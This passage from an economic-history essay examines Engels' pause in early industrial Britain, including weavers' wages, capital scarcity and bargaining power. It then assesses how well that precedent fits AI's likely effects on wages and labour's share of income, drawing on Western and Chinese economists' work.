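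Much of the fall in handloom weavers' pay came too early to be explained by the power loom, which usually gets the blame. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) puts weavers' pay at 240 pence in 1806 and 99 in 1820. Average pay across the cotton industry had fallen by a quarter by 1815, and in 1813 Britain had only 2,400 power looms. Weaving was easy to learn and needed little equipment, and the number of handloom weavers was still growing, so newcomers probably drove pay down before machines did. By 1833 there were at least 100,000 power looms, and hand weavers could not compete. People recalled weavers working four days a week in the good years, but by the 1830s weavers were thought to work six days a week, for 14 to 16 hours a day.

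A collapse like this need not show up in the national average. Allen estimates that handloom weavers made up about 10 per cent of adult male workers in the early nineteenth century. In a hypothetical group of 100 workers, ten are weavers and everyone earns 20 shillings a week. If the weavers' pay falls to 8 shillings and everyone else's rises to 21 shillings and 4 pence, the average is still 20 shillings, because the majority's gain of less than 7 per cent offsets the weavers' loss of 60 per cent. If eight of the weavers then find work at the higher rate, the average rises by about 5 per cent, even though pay has not risen further in any trade.

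Wages did diverge in this way in Lancashire. Allen finds that building labourers earned about a quarter more than weavers in 1770 and three times as much by 1840. The building labourers' real earnings doubled by 1850, while farm labourers gained a little. However, Acemoglu and Johnson find few gains in building, farming or mining by 1820 to make up for the losses in cotton.

### New tasks and bargaining power

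Acemoglu and Restrepo describe production as a set of tasks, each done by people or machines. When a machine takes over a task, it displaces the workers who did it. It also lowers costs, which raises output and the demand for workers in the remaining tasks. Suppose a task costs 10 shillings by hand. A machine that does it for 9 shillings displaces the same worker as one that does it for 2, but saves 1 shilling instead of 8. Workers are therefore most at risk from machines only slightly cheaper than they are.

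Automation always lowers labour's share in the industry that adopts it. The share recovers if the economy creates new tasks that people do better than machines. In American farming, for example, mechanisation cut labour's share of income from 33 to 17 per cent between 1850 and 1870, but workers moved into industry, where labour's share rose from 47 per cent in 1850 to 55 per cent by 1890.

In Allen's 2009 model, the pause ends on its own because high profits fund the missing capital. When automation displaces workers, no similar process ensures that wages recover, and they can lag for as long as automation outpaces the creation of new tasks. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that new tasks mattered little in Britain before the railways of the 1830s and became widespread only after about 1850. Crafts sees them earlier, in the growth of lower-middle-class jobs before 1846, which would mean that new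 work was already appearing during the pause.

Acemoglu and Johnson think workers also needed power to raise their wages. Fewer than one in ten British men could vote before 1832, workers had no legal right to bargain collectively, and factory owners informally agreed not to hire people who had quit a neighbouring mill. Drawing on the historian E. P. Thompson, they add that weavers lost control over their hours and pace of work in the factory, which weakened them further. In this account, the pause ended in the second half of the nineteenth century, as trade unions and the vote spread and new technology created better jobs.

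They connect this history to the economist David Ricardo, who argued in Parliament in 1819 that machines did not reduce the need for workers, but retracted this view in a chapter he added to his *Principles* in 1821. They think the weavers' distress probably changed his mind, but admit that nobody has pinpointed when this happened.

The best evidence offered that weak bargaining power held wages down is the pay of cotton factory workers, who used the new machines but whose real pay rose little before 1850. They earned 121 pence a week in 1806 and 124 in 1820, a fall of about 10 per cent after inflation. But competition could also explain this. Mills competed hard on price, so much of the gain from better machines went to cloth buyers, and the mills could hire women and children cheaply.

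The timing also fits the bargaining-power explanation poorly. Acemoglu and Johnson accept that average real wages grew steadily from the mid- or late 1830s, but most working men in the towns could not vote until 1867. Bargaining power may explain why cotton workers got no rise until mid-century, but it does not explain why the national average began rising before then.

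## The pause as a precedent for AI

People who compare AI with the Industrial Revolution use Engels' pause to argue that workers receive the gains from a new technology late, that owners of capital take most of the gains in the meantime, and that the lag ends by itself. The British evidence for late gains is fairly good, but on Crafts's figures capital gained mainly at the expense of landowners. Whether the lag ended by itself depends on its cause. If the recovery depended on wider voting rights or cheaper grain, it was not automatic.

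### From robots to AI

The comparison is older than the current wave of AI. The economist Tyler Cowen used it to warn about automation in a Bloomberg column excerpted on Marginal Revolution (2017). He noted that British consumption per head rose by only about 22 per cent between 1760 and 1831, or less than 0.3 per cent a year, and blamed economic turmoil, adjustment costs and war. His argument is that the gains came late, and it doesn't depend on capitalists having taken them.

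Allen made the comparison himself that October in an essay called *Lessons from history for the future of work*, published in a special issue of *Nature*. The issue's editorial, *Science must examine the future of work* (2017), cites Allen on how technology has put people out of jobs for centuries. A blog post from the RSA, a British charity, *An economy and society stuck in low gear?* (2017), summarises his argument that technology destroys skilled work and the displaced workers move into jobs with low pay and low productivity, where their arrival lowers pay further. This argument is closer to Allen's 2016 account of the hand trades than to his 2009 model.

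The economist Carl Benedikt Frey did more than anyone else to spread the comparison, mainly through his book *The Technology Trap* (2019). A year earlier, Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) had invoked the Luddites in *Political Machinery*, a study of automation and American voters that used data supplied by Allen. In *The future began four decades ago* (Axios, 2019), Frey said that "if we extrapolate from the past, we shouldn't be assured". He thought the computer age resembled the decades before 1840 because new technology in both periods mostly replaced workers instead of helping them. He gave the telescope, which put nobody out of work, as an example of a helpful technology and the automatic elevator as an example of one that replaces workers.

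By 2026 the comparison had entered AI policy debates. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a percentage surcharge on the price of tokens, the fragments of text by which companies bill for AI use. It cites the pause to show that living standards could "plummet" for forty years even if new jobs eventually appear. This overstates the precedent, because in Allen's estimates the average wage was flat rather than falling. The paper also cites Allen for the view that workers' weak bargaining power held wages down, but his 2009 article attributes the stagnation to scarce capital.

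The case for the tax depends partly on what caused the British pause. If the cause was weak bargaining power, taxing AI and spending the money on citizens might shorten a new pause. If it was scarce capital, a tax that cut AI companies' profits could slow investment and prolong a new pause. Irwin and colleagues partly avoid this problem by proposing to tax only final consumption, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt.

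### The Chinese debate of autumn 2026

Chinese economists took up the term in the autumn of 2026, and they disagree most about whether a pause ends by itself. *How an "Engels' Pause" Forms in the Age of AI* (Qi Hao, 2026) gives a Marxist account in which pauses recur throughout the history of capitalism. Qi, an economist at Renmin University, argues that AI companies paid little or nothing for the books and web pages they used to train their models, and that AI strengthens employers by making jobs simpler and less secure. Qi also thinks Western countries are especially exposed, because decades of industrial decline left them with many jobs in design, management and planning, which AI can do.

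*How to Avoid an "Engels' Pause" in the AI Wave* (Zhang Yi, 2026) calls the pause a temporary lag that good policy can shorten. Zhang, chief economist at Financial Street Securities, wants industries that use a lot of AI to negotiate pay rises linked to productivity, and some of the gains to go into shorter hours. In industrial Britain, by contrast, the working year probably grew longer. Zhang quotes the figures of 46 and 12 per cent as though they came from Engels's 1845 book, but they are Allen's, and Zhang doesn't mention that they are disputed.

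*Don't Let "Engels' Pause" Recur in the AI Era* (2026), on the financial site Eastmoney, reports on a seminar held that October. Su Jian of Peking University was the most optimistic speaker, arguing that sewing machines and computers had created new demand and new industries. Wang Song of the Central Party School argued that rich countries escaped earlier pauses through collective bargaining, new kinds of work and unequal trade with poorer countries, and that digital technology is now changing all of those conditions.

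The most careful comparison is *Will Engels' Pause Recur?* (2026), a four-part series by the economists Li Jia and Zhang Dandan in the business publication Caixin. They start from Allen's model and conclude that it is uncertain whether the pause will recur. In their view, capital is scarce again, as it was in 1800, but this time more capital may not raise wages.

### Allen's conditions today

In Allen's 2009 model, the pause depends on scarce capital, saving that is slow to catch up, a fast-growing workforce, and machines that still need workers. AI matches some of these conditions better than others.

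Capital does look scarce. Li and Zhang point out that AI models improved within a few years and cost little to copy, while the chips, data centres and power supplies they run on take time to build. In early industrial Britain, capital was limited by how much capitalists saved, whereas today a company can raise the money and still have to wait for an electricity connection.

Of the conditions behind Engels' pause, slow saving applies least to AI. British investment took about seventy years to nearly double as a share of output. According to a White House report cited by Irwin and colleagues, AI investment added 1.3 per cent to American GDP in the first half of 2025. Li and Zhang therefore doubt that a shortage of capital would last for decades.

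They add that AI equipment loses its value quickly, which could keep capital scarce for longer. In Allen's model, capital wears out at 2.4 per cent a year, so owners must spend 2.4 pounds a year to maintain a stock worth 100 pounds. If chips lost a fifth of their value each year, maintaining a stock of chips worth 100 pounds would take 20 pounds a year. More of each year's investment would go on replacement, leaving less to enlarge the stock.

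The workforce condition doesn't hold today if the workforce includes only people. Allen's model produces no pause without population growth, and in most rich countries the workforce is now shrinking or growing more slowly than Britain's did then. But AI that can do a whole job adds to the supply of labour much as a new worker would. Each running copy needs computing power, as each new British worker needed housing and tools, but the copy's earnings go to its owner.

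Frey stresses that British machines replaced people, while Li and Zhang stress that the machines needed people to run them. Both are right, because the power loom displaced the hand weaver but needed someone in the mill to tend it. Mill owners who built more looms had to hire more workers, so capital accumulation could eventually raise wages. Li and Zhang argue that AI may break this link, since more computing power can directly widen the range of tasks that machines do without workers.

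### If machines can do without workers

The bread country shows what happens when the link breaks. As before, ten bakers earn 60 loaves each and the oven owner gets 200. The owner then keeps adding ovens while the bakers' skills stay the same. If the elasticity of substitution between ovens and bakers is 0.2, an oven is of little use without a baker. At 2, it can do much of a baker's work, and if the two are perfect substitutes, an oven can bake without a baker.

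| Ovens | Elasticity 0.2: wage and labour share | Elasticity 2: wage and labour share | Perfect substitutes: wage and labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 loaves, 75% | 60 loaves, 75% | 60 loaves, 75% |
| 4 times as many | 86 loaves, nearly 100% | 75 loaves, 60% | 60 loaves, 43% |
| 16 times as many | 86 loaves, nearly 100% | 105 loaves, 43% | 60 loaves, 16% |

With an elasticity of 0.2, extra ovens soon sit idle because there are too few bakers, so almost all the income goes to the bakers. This is an extreme version of how Allen's pause ends. At an elasticity of 2, labour's share falls with every round of investment, but the wage rises by three quarters because each baker still produces more with more ovens. If ovens need no bakers at all, the wage never rises and the pause never ends. Output grows almost fivefold, and the owner gets all of the growth.

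Capital accumulation restores labour's share of income only when the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is below one. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel build on this point in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025). They argue that capital and labour have so far been complements, so accumulating capital raised wages and limited inequality. Once AI and robots can do the work, they argue, that limit disappears and a growing share of income goes to the owners of capital. Their argument is compatible with wages rising for a long time, because it concerns shares of income.

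Wages could also fall, but the table can't show this because the bakers keep all their tasks. Li and Zhang apply Acemoglu and Restrepo's task framework to AI and conclude that the outcome depends largely on whether companies use AI to do existing work more cheaply or to create new products and industries.

### Can a falling labour share raise wages?

*Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) offers the most optimistic theory. The wage equals labour's share of output multiplied by output per hour. Automation lowers the share, but it can raise output per hour enough that the wage rises overall. Autor and Kausik prove that in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on the amount of capital per hour of work.

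The argument is easiest to follow when the elasticity is one. Write λ for labour's share, k for capital per hour worked and A for total factor productivity:

wage = λ × A × k^(1−λ)

Lowering λ reduces the first term and, if k is greater than one, raises the last. The wage is highest when λ equals 1 divided by the natural logarithm of k. If k is $200, lowering labour's share from 60 to 50 per cent raises output by 70 per cent and the wage by 42 per cent. The wage is then highest when labour's share is 19 per cent.

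Autor and Kausik fitted a version with a variable elasticity to the United States from 1954 to 2019, and to ten European countries and Japan from 1995 to about 2021. They estimate that labour's share is above the wage-maximising level in all twelve countries. In the United States, a fall of 1 per cent in the share (from 60 per cent to 59.4 per cent, for example) raises the average wage by 2.4 per cent. The share fell by about 0.1 per cent a year, which implies that this added roughly 0.24 per cent a year to wage growth. They calculate that this was 15.7 per cent of all American real wage growth over the period.

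A serious weakness of the formula is that its result depends on the units used for capital. If the same $200 is counted in thousands of dollars, k becomes 0.2, and lowering labour's share from 60 to 50 per cent, with A held constant as before, now cuts the wage by 29 per cent. Modelling a shift of work from people to machines requires an assumption about how much capital can replace one hour of labour. In this formula, that assumption depends on the unit of measurement, and measuring capital in dollars sets one dollar of capital equal to one hour of work. The estimate of 15.7 per cent and the result for the twelve countries rely on the same assumption.

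The general point still holds, since the middle case in the bread table also has a rising wage and a falling labour share. But whether AI will have this effect depends on how productive it is at the tasks it takes over, and data that end by 2021 can't show that. If labour's share falls because companies gain market power, Autor and Kausik expect wages to fall too. They add that automation may reduce pay in some sectors even if it raises the average wage.

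### Pay, productivity and young workers

A new Engels' pause would need fast growth in output, and the American evidence for that is weak so far. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, notes that output per hour grew at an annual rate of 1.8 per cent in the last quarter of 2025. During the computer boom around 2000, it grew by about 3 per cent a year. A measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which removes the effect of working people and machines harder, shows growth of only 0.2 per cent over the year. These figures stop at the end of 2025, so they exclude any later effects of newer AI systems.

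The fall in labour's share of income looks more like Engels' pause. Qi puts the share at 51.6 per cent of American income in 2025, five percentage points lower than in 2000, which means that pay grew about 0.37 percentage points a year more slowly than output. That is between Crafts's gap of 0.16 points for 1800 to 1830 and Allen's of 0.63, although the British gaps adjust wages for the cost of living and the American one does not.

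AI can't have caused most of this decline. Autor and Kausik cite official figures, which define labour's share differently and show it falling from 67.8 per cent in 1987 to 58.4 per cent in 2019, three years before ChatGPT came out. In the other eleven countries they studied, the share rose slightly on average between 1995 and 2021. Those countries had computers and robots too, so technology alone is a poor explanation for the American fall. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank in Washington, argues in *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* that policies favouring employers have slowed American wage growth, and that AI has little to do with it.

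Britain fits the precedent less well because it has had no productivity boom for workers to miss out on. When the RSA made the comparison in 2017, it found that pay and productivity had diverged in both countries, but it also described British productivity growth as "anaemic".

The most direct evidence about AI concerns young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used American payroll records and found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed occupations had fallen by 16 per cent relative to less exposed ones, while pay had changed much less. Irwin and colleagues cite it for a 16 per cent rise in unemployment in AI-exposed early-career jobs, but payroll records do not count the unemployed. The fall in employment could be an early sign of displacement, but it covers one age group in certain occupations and is different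 from a lag in average wages.

### Arguing from one industrial revolution

In *The Past and Future of Work*, the economic historians Schneider and Vipond (2023) complain that most books on automation, with the exception of Frey's, include a superficial chapter of history with a happy ending. They still think the First Industrial Revolution may be the best parallel for AI, and possibly the only one, because it may have displaced more workers than any later wave of technology. It replaced human muscle and dexterity on a large scale, and AI companies now hope to do the same with human thought. They think digital technology before AI mostly helped workers instead of replacing them.

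This reasoning is partly circular. The Industrial Revolution is the right precedent only if AI displaces labour on a similar scale, which is what people use the precedent to predict. A single case also can't separate the effects of causes that arrived together, and after two centuries historians still disagree about what held British wages down.

Schneider and Vipond collect several more cases from individual trades. When steam replaced sail, steamships paid an average wage 40 per cent higher than sailing ships because they needed engineers, but skilled seamen and sailmakers lost work. Mechanisation eliminated about 150,000 jobs in British bootmaking and created 142,000, but the displaced workers did not get the new jobs. Hand spinning had employed up to a fifth of British women and children in the late eighteenth century. Little work replaced it, and the effects of the job losses lasted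 until at least the 1830s.
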